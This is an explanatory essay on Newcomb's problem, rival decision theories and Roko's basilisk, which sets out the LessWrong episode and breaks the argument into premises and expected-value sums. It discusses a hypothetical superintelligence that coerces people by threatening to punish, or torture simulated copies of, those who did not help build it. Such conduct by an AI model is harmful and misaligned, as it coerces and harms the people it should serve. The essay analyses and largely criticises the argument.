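# Roko's basilisk and Newcomb's problem: is it rational to act on a punishment foreseen from a near-perfect predictor?

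## Newcomb's problem and the theories that answer it

Roko's basilisk is an argument posted on the internet forum LessWrong in 2010 by a user writing under the name Roko. According to the argument, a future superintelligence (an artificial intelligence far more capable than any person) might punish people who foresaw it and did not help to build it, and this possibility gives them a reason to help now. Nobody delivers the threat, so it can only work on someone who reasons about what the superintelligence would do and supposes that the superintelligence can work out what she chose.

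This kind of reasoning predates the basilisk. It comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain, and from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that has divided the field for more than fifty years. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first treatment of it in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*.

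In Newcomb's problem, a chooser faces two boxes. A clear box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before she chooses, a predictor with an excellent record predicts her choice and sets the contents of the closed box. It puts the million inside if it expects her to take only the closed box, and leaves the box empty if it expects her to take both. She knows all of these facts when she chooses.

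| | Predictor expected one box (closed box full) | Predictor expected two boxes (closed box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| She takes both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

### Dominance against expected value

In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Gardner gave most of his *Scientific American* column to Nozick, who restated the puzzle for general readers. To block one easy escape, Nozick stipulated that the predictor also leaves the closed box empty if it foresees that the chooser will decide by chance, such as by tossing a coin. He then presented two arguments, found both powerful, and said the difficulty was to explain what is wrong with one of them.

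The dominance argument favours taking both boxes. The million dollars is either already in the closed box or not. If it is there, taking both boxes pays 1,001,000 dollars and taking only the closed box pays 1,000,000. If it is not, taking both pays 1,000 dollars and taking only the closed box pays nothing. Taking both pays 1,000 dollars more in either case, so it dominates, meaning that it does better in every possible state of the world. Nozick also considered a version in which the closed box has a transparent back and someone has been looking into it for a week. Whatever that onlooker sees, she knows that the two boxes together hold 1,000 dollars more than the closed one.

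The expected-value argument favours taking only the closed box. People who do so nearly always find a million in it, while people who take both boxes nearly always find it empty. Leslie (1991) illustrates the argument's appeal by imagining that he has already faced the boxes twenty thousand times, often choosing as randomly as he could at the last moment, and that the predictor was right every time.

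The sum behind the argument is short. Let R be the predictor's accuracy, the probability that the prediction matches the choice, and let it be the same for either choice. The expected value of an option is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Taking one box pays 1,000,000 with probability R and nothing otherwise, so it is worth

1,000,000R.

Taking both pays 1,000 with probability R and 1,001,000 with probability 1 − R, so it is worth

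1,000R + 1,001,000(1 − R) = 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − R).

If the predictor is accurate with probability R, taking one box has the higher expected value when 1,000,000R > 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − R), which simplifies to R > 0.5005. With a 90% accurate predictor, taking one box is worth 900,000 dollars on average and taking both is worth 101,000. With a predictor no better than a coin toss, taking both is worth 1,000 dollars more.

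A predictor very slightly better than chance is therefore enough to produce the conflict. Many of the people who wrote to *Scientific American* worked out the 0.5005 cut-off and saw no further puzzle, though Nozick pointed out that the figure assumes each extra dollar is worth as much as the last. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gave the general threshold as (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one. He also let the accuracy differ between one-boxers and two-boxers, and found that only the average matters. A predictor that spots 90% of two-boxers but only 20% of one-boxers averages 0.55, and one-boxing still comes out ahead, with an expected 200,000 dollars against 101,000. One-boxing comes out ahead whenever the closed box is more likely to be full for a one-boxer than for a two-boxer by more than r, which here is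 one chance in a thousand. If the large prize were a billion dollars, the gap would only need to exceed one in a million.

### Evidence and influence

Both arguments use plausible principles, but their conclusions conflict, so at least one principle must be restricted or rejected. Dominance reasoning plainly fails in some cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail the exam, so he may as well not study. He mistakenly treats passing and failing as fixed, when studying changes their probability. A natural repair is to allow dominance reasoning only where the states of the world are probabilistically independent of the act. In Newcomb's problem they are not independent, since a full box is much more likely given one-boxing, so this restriction would favor one-boxing.

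Nozick had proposed this repair himself and then rejected it. He imagined a person who knows that one of two men, S or T, is his father. S died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and the gene for it also brings a tendency towards the scholarly life. T had neither the disease nor the tendency. The son must decide between graduate school and professional baseball, and mildly prefers graduate school. If he enrols, that is evidence that S is his father and that he will die young. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason. The career is evidence about the gene but has no influence on it. He concluded that dominance depends on whether the act affects the state itself, not just our estimate of it. He added that we can't assume the answer to a clear case also holds for an unclear one, because whatever makes Newcomb's problem harder might also make its answer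 different.

Two decision theories grew out of this disagreement. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. An evidential theorist uses the probability of each state *given* the act, as in the R sum above, and takes one box whenever R exceeds 0.5005. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose effects are expected to be best. A causal theorist asks how likely each state would be *if she were to* perform the act. Since the prediction lies in the past, the probability q that the closed box is full is the same whichever act she picks. Taking one box is then worth 1,000,000q dollars and taking both is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000q, so taking both is worth 1,000 dollars more however accurate the predictor is.

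The son in Nozick's story illustrates a problem with EDT, at least in its plain form. (Some evidential theorists have refined the theory to avoid such results, and some of these refinements also lead to two-boxing.) A stranger problem arises if the chooser may look inside the closed box before deciding, or pay a fee not to. Wells works through this case in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*. Once an evidential theorist has seen the contents, her choice gives her no further evidence about them, so she will take both boxes. That makes it likely that the predictor expected this and left the closed box empty. With a 90% accurate predictor, she expects 101,000 dollars if she looks and 900,000 if she doesn't, so she would pay up to 799,000 dollars not to look, even though the contents are already fixed. The simpler problem with CDT is that its followers usually leave with 1,000 dollars.

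### A Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

Lewis argued that Newcomb's problem is less contrived than it looks, because people meet it all the time as a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two people in separate rooms each choose whether to cooperate or defect. With Newcomb's money, each receives 1,000,000 dollars if both cooperate and 1,000 if both defect; if they differ, the defector receives 1,001,000 and the cooperator nothing. Defecting amounts to taking a thousand dollars, and cooperating to leaving it. Each player gets a million exactly when the *other* player leaves the thousand, and neither can affect what the other does. Replacing "the other player leaves the thousand" with "the predictor expects me to leave the thousand" gives Newcomb's problem. The other player's choice serves as the prediction, as long as the two players are somewhat alike.

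When the other player is an exact copy, the prisoner's dilemma fully matches Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist still defects, because her choice has no effect on her copy's and defecting gets her 1,000 dollars more whatever the copy does. Her copy reasons the same way, so each gets 1,000 dollars. An evidential decision theorist cooperates, because her cooperation is strong evidence that her copy is cooperating too, and each gets a million dollars. Lewis defended defecting, and taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, however certain the players might be that they will decide alike.

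On the way to this result, Lewis removed parts of the original story that turned out not to matter. The problem requires only that some process with predictive power takes place and that the million depends on its outcome, whether or not anyone forms a belief about the chooser. His leading example is running a replica of the chooser. Lewis also argued that the prediction could take place at the same time as the choice, or even afterwards, without changing the problem, provided the choice has no effect on it. This is why Newcomb's problem can be applied to a predictor who lives later than the person it predicts.

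### The logical decision theories

Logical decision theories, the third family of answers, are meant to let a person collect the million without making the son's mistake about baseball. A person following one of them chooses as if she were settling the output of her decision procedure wherever it is run or predicted, in her own head or elsewhere.

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out timeless decision theory (TDT) in 2010. The chooser treats her deliberation as an abstract computation and asks what would follow from each result it might have, including for copies and predictions of it. Wei Dai had proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) the year before. In UDT, the chooser selects the policy (a rule for what to do in each situation she might meet) that looks best before she has observed anything, and she keeps to it even after learning which situation she is in. Functional decision theory (FDT) is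 the later and more academic statement of the approach. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a chooser who treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?"

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one displays 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, the other will almost certainly display 7336 too, though neither affects the other. They call this relation subjunctive dependence, which holds when two systems compute the same function. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the chooser and her copy compute the same function, so she compares only mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and she cooperates. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of her computes the same function as she does, or nearly the same one. She compares taking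 only the closed box, which is then probably full, with taking both boxes, in which case the closed one is probably empty, and she takes only the closed box.

So far functional decision theory agrees with EDT, but the two differ on what Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion problem, which has the same structure as Nozick's story of the son. The problem imagines that smoking is harmless, but that an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. A plain evidential theorist gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that she will get cancer. A functional theorist smokes, because the lesion contains no model of her and does not compute anything she computes. The source of a predictor's accuracy therefore matters to her, but not to a plain evidential theorist, who acts on any correlation.

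| Theory | The chooser's question | Newcomb's problem | Against a copy | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Which act would have the best effects? | Both boxes | Defect | Smoke |
| EDT | Which act would be the best news? | One box | Cooperate | Refrain |
| TDT, UDT, FDT | Which output of my decision procedure, or which policy, would turn out best? | One box | Cooperate | Smoke |

Yudkowsky and Soares claim further advantages for FDT, including resistance to blackmail. But choosing by policy also has awkward results. In the earlier version where the chooser may look into the closed box first, always taking one box is worth 900,000 dollars on average with a 90% accurate predictor, and always taking both is worth 101,000. A UDT chooser would prefer the first policy, so she would sometimes see that the closed box is empty and still leave the 1,000 dollars behind. Wells, who is not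 writing about UDT, calls a person who acts like this insane but grants that she ends up richer than everybody else.

### "Why aren't you rich?"

One-boxers taunt causal theorists by asking, "If you are so smart, why aren't you rich?" Wells sets out the argument behind the taunt as an inference to the best explanation. Over many rounds of Newcomb's problem, people who follow EDT grow much richer, on average, than people who follow CDT. According to this argument, the best explanation is that EDT is good advice and CDT is bad advice. Nobody disputes the difference in wealth, and causal theorists know that they will probably leave with 1,000 dollars.

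Two-boxers deny that one-boxers' greater winnings show that one-boxing is rational. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), replied that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because the closed box was already empty when they came to choose, and "the riches were reserved for the irrational." On his view, one-boxers end up richer because the predictor rewards people for a mistake it foresees.

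Wells develops the reply by changing one detail of the problem. In this version, the closed box holds a million dollars if an observer has judged that the chooser has blue eyes, and blue-eyed people happen to take one box while everyone else takes both. The one-boxers end up far richer because of their eye color, even though each of them gives up 1,000 dollars by leaving the other box. Wells sees no relevant difference if Newcomb's predictor works from a brain scan and fills the box for people with some neural property that one-boxers tend to have. In both cases, the one-boxers had a better opportunity and used it slightly badly. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* makes a related suggestion, that the mark of a rational chooser is the wealth she creates over the long run, which can differ from the wealth she ends up with.

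Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem can be rigged. A predictor could enrich only those people who pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and nobody would adopt alphabetical decision theory as a result. They deny that Newcomb's problem is rigged in this way, because the predictor responds only to what a person will decide, not to how she decides it, and anyone can qualify for the million by being predictably disposed to take one box. Their disagreement with Wells is over whether "being someone the predictor expects to take one box" is a circumstance, like eye colour, or something the chooser settles by deciding. Her decision is up to her, unlike her eye colour, and the brain-scan version is persuasive partly because it describes that decision through a property that sounds just as fixed.

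Lewis did not think that his reply should convert anyone. He wanted all sides to accept that a good enough predictor can arrange for irrational people to be rich, whatever rationality is, but he found that one-boxers can consistently reject this principle. Suppose a predictor announces that it will reward whichever choice is irrational according to EDT. The expected reward would make that choice rational according to EDT, which is a contradiction. An evidential theorist can therefore never expect an irrational choice to be the richly rewarded one, and Lewis called the result a standoff.

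Philosophers agree more about what to do before the prediction is made. A causal theorist who learns of the game before the predictor has studied her would bind herself to one-boxing, since the commitment would then *cause* the box to be filled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise along these lines, in which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box but irrational to act on it. Philosophers still disagree about what someone should do if she faces the boxes without having made such a commitment or cultivated such a disposition.

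The taunt does not always favour EDT. Wells describes a case in which everyone has the same opportunity. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for 6,000 dollars or a bill for 4,000, and the chooser may either take the box free or pay 3,000 for it. A predictor guesses which she will do, then turns a light on or leaves it off by a rule that depends on both its guess and the box's contents. She can look at the light before choosing, or pay 2,000 dollars not to. Wells sets the rule so that, whether the light is on or off, buying the box is strong enough evidence of the cheque for EDT to recommend it. An evidential theorist foresees that she would buy the box if she looked, so she pays the 2,000, takes the box free and loses 1,000 dollars a round on average. A causal theorist looks, takes the box free whatever the light shows, and gains 1,000 on average. Since neither the predictor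 nor the chooser affects what is in the box, a functional theorist would presumably do the same as the causal one. The case is good evidence that EDT has a fault of its own, but it does not show that two-boxing is right in the original problem, where the money does depend on the prediction.

### How opinion divides

Public and professional opinion have leaned in opposite directions. Gardner reported in his column that, of the first 148 letters *Scientific American* received, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Most of the rest held that the set-up was impossible or inconsistent. Among academic philosophers, two-boxing has a modest lead. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, described in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023), 39.0% accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.2% favoured one, and 30.8% gave some other answer. These figures, from PhilPapers' *Survey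 Results*, cover 1,071 respondents; another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

Decision theorists are less evenly split. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a breakdown of the same survey, reports that 73% of them favor taking two boxes and 21% favor taking one. The group has only 48 people, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the lean is large. An argument that works only if one-boxing is rational therefore relies on a premise that most of these specialists reject.

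## Writing out the basilisk argument as premises

Popular versions of the basilisk argument run several claims together, which makes it hard to tell whether the argument depends on one-boxing being rational. FreethoughtBlogs' *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), for instance, describes a benevolent AI that coerces people into building it by threatening to clone them and torture the clones. The demand in Roko's own post was different, and he wrote the post to argue against building such an AI.

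### What Roko posted

On 23 July 2010, Roko published "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick" on LessWrong. He had introduced the altruist's burden in a post the day before. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a detailed but hostile account of the affair, describes the burden as the problem of how to give everything one can to the most important cause without feeling guilty about neglecting loved ones. Some donors had partners who threatened to leave them for giving away too much of the couple's money. The cause was reducing the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, known as existential risk. The donations went to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Yudkowsky's research group, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

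In the second post, Roko imagined a superintelligence that has no rivals and is good for humanity as a whole. He suggested that it "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" but gave less than 100% of their disposable income. Donors who foresaw this would give more, making a good outcome more likely. People who had ignored the subject would live in comfort, while a large share of the donors, perhaps the less generous half, would live in hell. Roko added that a donor who reasons this way and gives more out of fear is even more likely to be punished. He called the arrangement unjust, but thought a utilitarian, who judges acts by the total welfare they produce, would accept this kind of injustice.

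His objection was to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the goal of a "Friendly" superintelligent AI. The proposal starts from the worry that people cannot simply write down what they want and program it in. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry on CEV explains that the AI would instead predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to their own ideals. It would do this for humanity as a whole and look for the desires that converge. Yudkowsky warned that his text would soon be out of date, and then added a note that this had happened within two days, but RationalWiki reports that people still discussed CEV as a current plan in 2010.

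Roko's reasoning about CEV went roughly as follows. More than 150,000 people die every day, and an AI acting on humanity's considered wishes would try to prevent those deaths. The sooner it existed, the more people it could save. If the prospect of punishment made donors give more, and their money made the AI arrive sooner, then for a utilitarian AI the lives saved could outweigh the suffering of a few donors. Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI with this goal. In the comments he proposed to replace CEV with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers", meaning people who work or donate to reduce existential risk.

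Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, stressed that Roko was arguing against building such an AI, because so many retellings had reversed his purpose. He quotes an exchange in which a commenter, Gerard, objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates and no extra donations. Roko replied, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." Bensinger attributes the confusion to mixing up the statement "if P, then Q" with the argument "P, therefore Q". Roko claimed that if people build an AI of this kind, it will punish donors who held back. A frightened reader adds the premise that people *will* build it, and concludes that she should donate. Roko instead added the premise that the punishment would be intolerable, and concluded that people should not build it. Bensinger had seen no documented case of anyone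 using the argument to raise money.

As a case against CEV, the post is roundabout. One reply under Bensinger's article reduces it to the argument that utilitarians will commit atrocities for the greater good and CEV is utilitarian, so CEV is dangerous. Roko assumed both premises, and the second is doubtful, since most people, on reflection, would presumably not want an AI that tortures its own supporters. Yudkowsky later wrote that obviously no CEV-based agent would ever do this. Another commenter there answered that the decision theory was essential to Roko's point. A utilitarian AI following CDT would have no reason to punish people for past choices, so Roko's target was the combination of utilitarian goals and a theory that recommends one-boxing, both of which were popular on LessWrong. This seems the better reading, since most of the post would otherwise be unnecessary.

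Roko also offered donors a way out, the "Quantum Billionaire Trick" of his title. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that could happen does happen in some branch of reality, so someone who buys a lottery ticket wins in some branch. If she has firmly committed to giving any winnings to AI research, a version of her makes an enormous donation, and Roko thought that this would fulfil her side of the bargain. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure". The trick looks weak even if the many-worlds interpretation is correct. Lotteries pay out less than they take in, so the average donation across all the branches is smaller than the price of the ticket. A punisher that wanted more money for AI research would get more by demanding direct donations.

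### The deletion, the ban and the readers

Yudkowsky replied with an angry comment, partly in capital letters, in which he called Roko an idiot. According to RationalWiki, he deleted the post and its discussion within four hours. He then banned the topic from the site. The ban lasted about five years, and Bensinger announced in October 2015 that it was no longer in effect. Copies of the post survive elsewhere. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (Singler 2018), an anthropological study, cites a copy on RationalWiki and lists the original as "deleted by LessWrong".

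Many people took the ban as proof that Yudkowsky believed the argument. A reply under Bensinger's article lists the three reasons Yudkowsky gave for the ban. He didn't want more readers to brood on the idea and have nightmares, he feared that some *variant* of it might work, and he was outraged that Roko had published something Roko himself thought would put readers at risk. He also objected to the argument itself, chiefly because the AI would have no reason to carry out the punishment. The ban brought the post far more attention than it would otherwise have had. Yudkowsky later called the deletion "a huge mistake", and LessWrong users in *Todays xkcd*, a thread about a comic strip that mentioned the basilisk, gave him credit for admitting it.

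There is some evidence that the idea distressed readers, but it is limited. Roko wrote in his post that one unnamed person at the Singularity Institute had worried about it so much that they had terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky's deletion notice refers to "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", without numbers or details. Later accounts are more dramatic. West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026), a blog post, repeats a claim from the magazine *Slate* that several LessWrong users had nightmares and came "to the point of breakdown". Roko left the site after the deletion, then returned briefly some months later to write that he wished he had never learned about these ideas. He put the probability of the harm he feared at about 1 in 500.

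There is even less evidence that people *believed* the argument. The *Slate* article described LessWrong users as "freaked out", but Bensinger points out that it left open how many of them, if any, accepted the argument. Most of the commenters who addressed it in 2010 rejected it, and Gwern, a long-standing user, later reported that only a few people seemed to take it very seriously. One critic replied to Bensinger that many users still considered the idea plausible enough to worry about, when they could have dismissed it as ridiculous. Both can be true. RationalWiki, which has no interest in protecting LessWrong's reputation, notes that some people suffered serious distress even though they were fairly sure that the problem was silly. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that the blogger Ziz LaSota did come to believe something similar, but she feared that a coalition of *unfriendly* AIs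 would torture her for trying to save the world, which is nearly the reverse of Roko's threat.

### Alice and Bob

The decision theory in Roko's argument is easier to see without the donors and the quantum mechanics. In a simpler case, Alice lives before Bob, and they never meet. Bob is a program that does things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. Alice has read Bob's whole program, so she knows this before he exists. If she is also certain that somebody will one day run the program, she seems to have a reason to leave the money.

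Bob's behaviour has no effect on Alice's earlier choice. But she chooses after reading his program, so she can respond to what he *would* do, just as a burglar can respond to a sign about a dog he never meets. This bears on the question of why a future AI would take so much trouble over something that "couldn't possibly influence past events", which West Coast Stat Views declines to discuss.

The threat works only if Bob is a program that would carry it out. If he follows CDT, he wouldn't. By the time he runs, Alice has either left the money or kept it, so hurting her would use up resources and change nothing. Alice can see this in his program, and she keeps her money. If Bob instead follows one of the logical decision theories, he can regard Alice's reading of his program as another run of his own decision procedure, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy. Alice may pay if she foresees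 that the procedure results in punishment, and she keeps the money if she foresees that it doesn't. Bob therefore has at least an apparent reason to be a program that punishes. Alternatively, his programmer could have fixed the response in advance, so that Bob would punish her whatever theory he followed. Roko's word "precommitted" covers both possibilities.

### The premises

Replacing Bob with the punisher and Alice with the target, we can write the argument as seven premises and a conclusion.

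1. A superintelligence will exist that would have benefited from earlier help and has the power to punish people who withheld it.
2. The target can work out, before it exists, that it would punish her for not helping.
3. The punisher can tell whether she helped.
4. It can harm her when the time comes, if necessary by harming a copy of her, and this harm matters to her.
5. It will actually carry out the punishment, although her choice is by then in the past.
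6. Giving in to a threat of this kind is rational.
7. The expected punishment outweighs the cost of helping, once she has allowed for how unlikely the punisher is and for any opposite threats.

Therefore, the target has a reason to help create the punisher.

Several of these premises are true by stipulation in the story of Alice and Bob. Alice has Bob's program, so she can work out what he will do, and she is certain that he will exist. A real person can't be certain that a future superintelligence will exist, and she has never seen its program because nobody has written one. The argument therefore needs some other support for these premises when it is applied to real people.

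The second and fifth premises are also each plausible only to the extent that the other is. A threat that the target cannot foresee gives her no reason to help, so the punisher gains nothing from being disposed to carry it out. And if the punisher would not carry it out, a target who predicts correctly will foresee no punishment. This distinguishes the basilisk from an ordinary blackmailer, who can tell his victim what he wants.

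The fourth premise mentions a copy because the target may be dead by the time the punisher exists. The victims in Roko's post seem to include people who are still alive, who could be punished without a copy. According to RationalWiki, he also suggested that the AI might simulate people, first to predict what they would do and then to punish the simulation for it. Retellings have made the copy central. West Coast Stat Views quotes a version by the writer Tom Chivers in which the AI threatens to make a perfect copy of your mind and torture it "for billions of subjective years".

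Roko's own conclusion relies mainly on the first five premises. Someone who accepts them can refuse to build the AI, as he recommended, without having to decide whether giving in would be rational. The last two premises are needed for the more famous conclusion, that giving in is rational.

### Who predicts whom

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor acts before the chooser, but in the basilisk argument the punisher comes after the target has acted, perhaps decades later. The punisher can use bank statements, emails and employment records to look up whether she helped, so it doesn't have to predict this.

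Lewis's point that a prediction may come after the choice does not remove this difference, because it holds only if the choice has no effect on the prediction. If the punisher works from records, a donation affects what it believes by changing the donor's bank statement, so the target's choice is a *cause* of her being punished or spared. A causal decision theorist who expects a tax audit next year pays her taxes to avoid the fine, and for the same reason she would help a punisher that she was sure would exist, read the records and act on them.

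The target faces a true Newcomb problem only if the records are gone and the punisher must judge her from evidence that her choice did not affect. It might, for example, reconstruct her character from letters she wrote years before she heard of existential risk, and infer whether she went on to help. Helping would then be evidence of a favourable judgment without causing it. A causal theorist would then refuse to help, just as she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but an evidential theorist might help.

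The essential prediction in the argument is the target's. Before the punisher exists, she has to judge whether it will punish people who didn't help, and she acts on that judgment. By the definition used for Newcomb's problem, this makes her the predictor. The punisher is the chooser, because it decides last, after she has acted on her prediction of its decision.

| Newcomb's problem | The basilisk argument |
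|---|---|
| The predictor forecasts what the chooser will do | The target forecasts what the punisher will do |
| It puts in the million if it expects her to leave the thousand | She helps if she expects the punisher to punish non-helpers |
| The chooser can then gain 1,000 dollars by taking both boxes | The punisher can then save resources by punishing nobody |
| Her gain does not change what is in the closed box | The saving does not change whether the target helped |

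Punishing corresponds to taking one box. In both cases the agent gives up a small, certain advantage and does better overall only if someone predicted this choice. An agent that follows CDT would therefore not punish, by the same dominance reasoning that leads it to take both boxes.

The punisher's position is harder than the ordinary chooser's. It has to punish only when the target did not help, and it knows from the records that she didn't. This corresponds to the version of Newcomb's problem in which the chooser has already seen that the closed box is empty, and there even an evidential theorist takes the thousand dollars. The punisher would need to be precommitted, or to be the sort of agent that keeps to a policy even after learning that the policy has failed in this case.

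The punisher would still want to predict whether the threat could have influenced the target at all. Punishing people who never heard of the idea, or who would have refused whatever they expected, brings no additional help. This is why Roko exempted people who ignored existential risk, and why he thought that worrying about the punishment made it more likely. Donation records alone can't show what the target would have done if she had formed different expectations. If she is dead, the punisher also has to work out what she was like in enough detail to rebuild her. RationalWiki objects that this would take an enormous amount of information that no longer exists. Both tasks require a detailed model of a particular person, which the punisher doesn't need in order to check whether she donated.

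### The running example

An example with Newcomb's numbers shows how the premises combine. Suppose helping costs the target $1,000 and the punishment would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Let q be the probability that there will be a punisher that can punish her and would actually do it. Let R now be the probability that it correctly judges whether she helped, and assume R is the same for helpers and non-helpers. The punisher punishes everyone it judges not to have helped.

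If the target helps, she pays 1,000 dollars for certain. She also runs a risk that the punisher exists and wrongly takes her for a non-helper, which has probability q(1 − R). Her expected cost is

1,000 + q(1 − R) × 1,000,000.

If she doesn't help, she pays nothing now, and the punisher exists and judges her correctly with probability qR. Her expected cost is

qR × 1,000,000.

Evidential decision theory favours helping when the second cost is larger than the first. Subtracting one from the other gives the condition

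q(2R − 1) × 1,000,000 > 1,000.

The factor 2R − 1 measures how much the punisher's judgment depends on what she did. It is 1 if the punisher is always right and 0 if it is no better than a coin toss. With a 90% accurate punisher it is 0.8, so helping is worth the cost if q is above 0.00125, or 1 in 800. If q were one half, refusing would cost her 450,000 dollars on average and helping would cost 51,000.

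When q = 1, the condition simplifies to R > 0.5005, which is the threshold from Newcomb's problem. As q falls, the punisher has to be more accurate:

| Probability of the punisher (q) | Accuracy above which EDT favours helping |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5005 |
| 0.1 | 0.505 |
| 0.01 | 0.55 |
| 0.002 | 0.75 |
| 0.001 or less | None |

The row for 0.002 treats Roko's figure of 1 in 500 as a value for q, though he did not quite present it that way. With these stakes, the target has no reason to help once q falls to 1 in 1,000, even with a perfect judge of past behaviour. More generally, helping is worthwhile when q(2R − 1) is greater than the loss from helping divided by the loss from the punishment. A punishment a thousand times worse would lower the cut-off for q by a factor of a thousand, and versions of the argument with billions of years of torture rely on this.

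The sum uses the same q whether or not the target helps. That is reasonable for one small donor but not for everybody together, since q falls to zero if everyone refuses to build the punisher. Roko wanted to lower q in this way, by having the AI's designers choose a goal that ruled out such punishment. Donors would then have no threat to weigh.

### The usual mistake

The numbers make the basilisk look like Newcomb's problem with a predictor that punishes. With q = 1, the target's results are as follows.

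| | Punisher judges that she helped | Punisher judges that she didn't |
|---|---|---|
| She helps | −1,000 | −1,001,000 |
| She doesn't help | 0 | −1,000,000 |

Subtracting 1,001,000 from every entry in the table for Newcomb's problem gives these same four numbers, with helping in place of taking one box, so the arithmetic is identical. But the two cases differ in who acts first and in whether one event causes another, which a payoff table does not show.

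Overlooking this leads to two mistaken conclusions, that a convinced two-boxer can ignore the basilisk and that a one-boxer must help. If a punisher with access to records were certain to exist and to carry out its threat, the formula above would apply to a causal theorist too, because her donation would cause the punisher to spare her. She can reply that a punisher who reasons as she does would have no motive to punish. The lean towards two-boxing among decision theorists therefore bears mainly on the fifth premise, which concerns the punisher's conduct. A one-boxer may still decline to help because she doubts that the punisher will exist or thinks it a bad policy to give in to threats.

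The other error concerns whose intelligence matters. The threat depends on a human forecasting what a superintelligence that nobody has yet designed will do. Making the superintelligence more intelligent does not improve that forecast, and may well make it worse. RationalWiki, explaining LessWrong users' interest in Newcomb's problem, mentions that a superintelligence might predict human behaviour almost perfectly. Readers who accept this may feel that they have accepted the hardest part of the basilisk argument, although they have not yet accepted that a human can predict the superintelligence.

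## Checking how the predictor could know your choice

Most versions of Newcomb's problem state how accurate the predictor is but not how it makes its predictions. The statistician Radford Neal blames this lack of concrete detail for fifty-seven years of argument without a settled answer. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) considers one predictor that sorts people into categories and goes by what similar people have done, and another that runs a detailed simulation of the chooser's thinking. He argues that CDT gives the right answer in both cases, recommending both boxes against the first predictor and one box against the second. The basilisk argument raises the same question about how the punisher could know about the target, and also about how the target could know about the punisher.

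### Prediction from categories

Groups of people differ, on average, in most of their habits, so they probably also differ in how often they take one box. A predictor could use ordinary information about a person to exploit this. Neal's example sorts people into 16 categories by whether they come from North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume over 1,300 cubic centimetres. These facts need not influence the choice directly. Height might help only because shorter people are more likely to be women, who might choose differently from men on average.

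The predictor also needs to know how often people in each category take one box. It can't just ask them, because people often behave differently when the money is real. Neal imagines an unscrupulous predictor that tells a sample of people they are playing the real game, bribes others to vouch for its record, and watches what the sample does. If their choices are less predictable than it claimed, it starts again with new people and claims a lower accuracy, until its claim matches what it can achieve. Every step is possible today, though cost and ethics make this unlikely ever to happen.

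The predictor has to be accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers separately. When the philosopher Robert Stalnaker first heard of the problem, he assumed that nearly everyone takes both boxes, so that a predictor could be right about 90% of the time by always predicting two boxes. Such a predictor would be wrong about every one-boxer.

Suppose instead that 80% of people belong to a category in which only 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor always predicts the more common choice in each category, it correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. It can make these rates equal, at about 77%, by predicting one box for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. By the evidential calculation, taking one box against this predictor is worth about 770,000 dollars and taking both is worth about 231,000.

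There is a little experimental evidence that prediction of this kind could work. In 1992, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky had 40 people play a series of Prisoner's Dilemma games, then told them, falsely, that a program from MIT had analysed their choices and predicted what they would do in a Newcomb problem. Of the 40, 65% took one box. The experimenters found afterwards that a simple rule applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma choices would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal notes that they chose the rule using the same 40 people, so it would probably be less accurate for others. The stakes were also only about a dollar.

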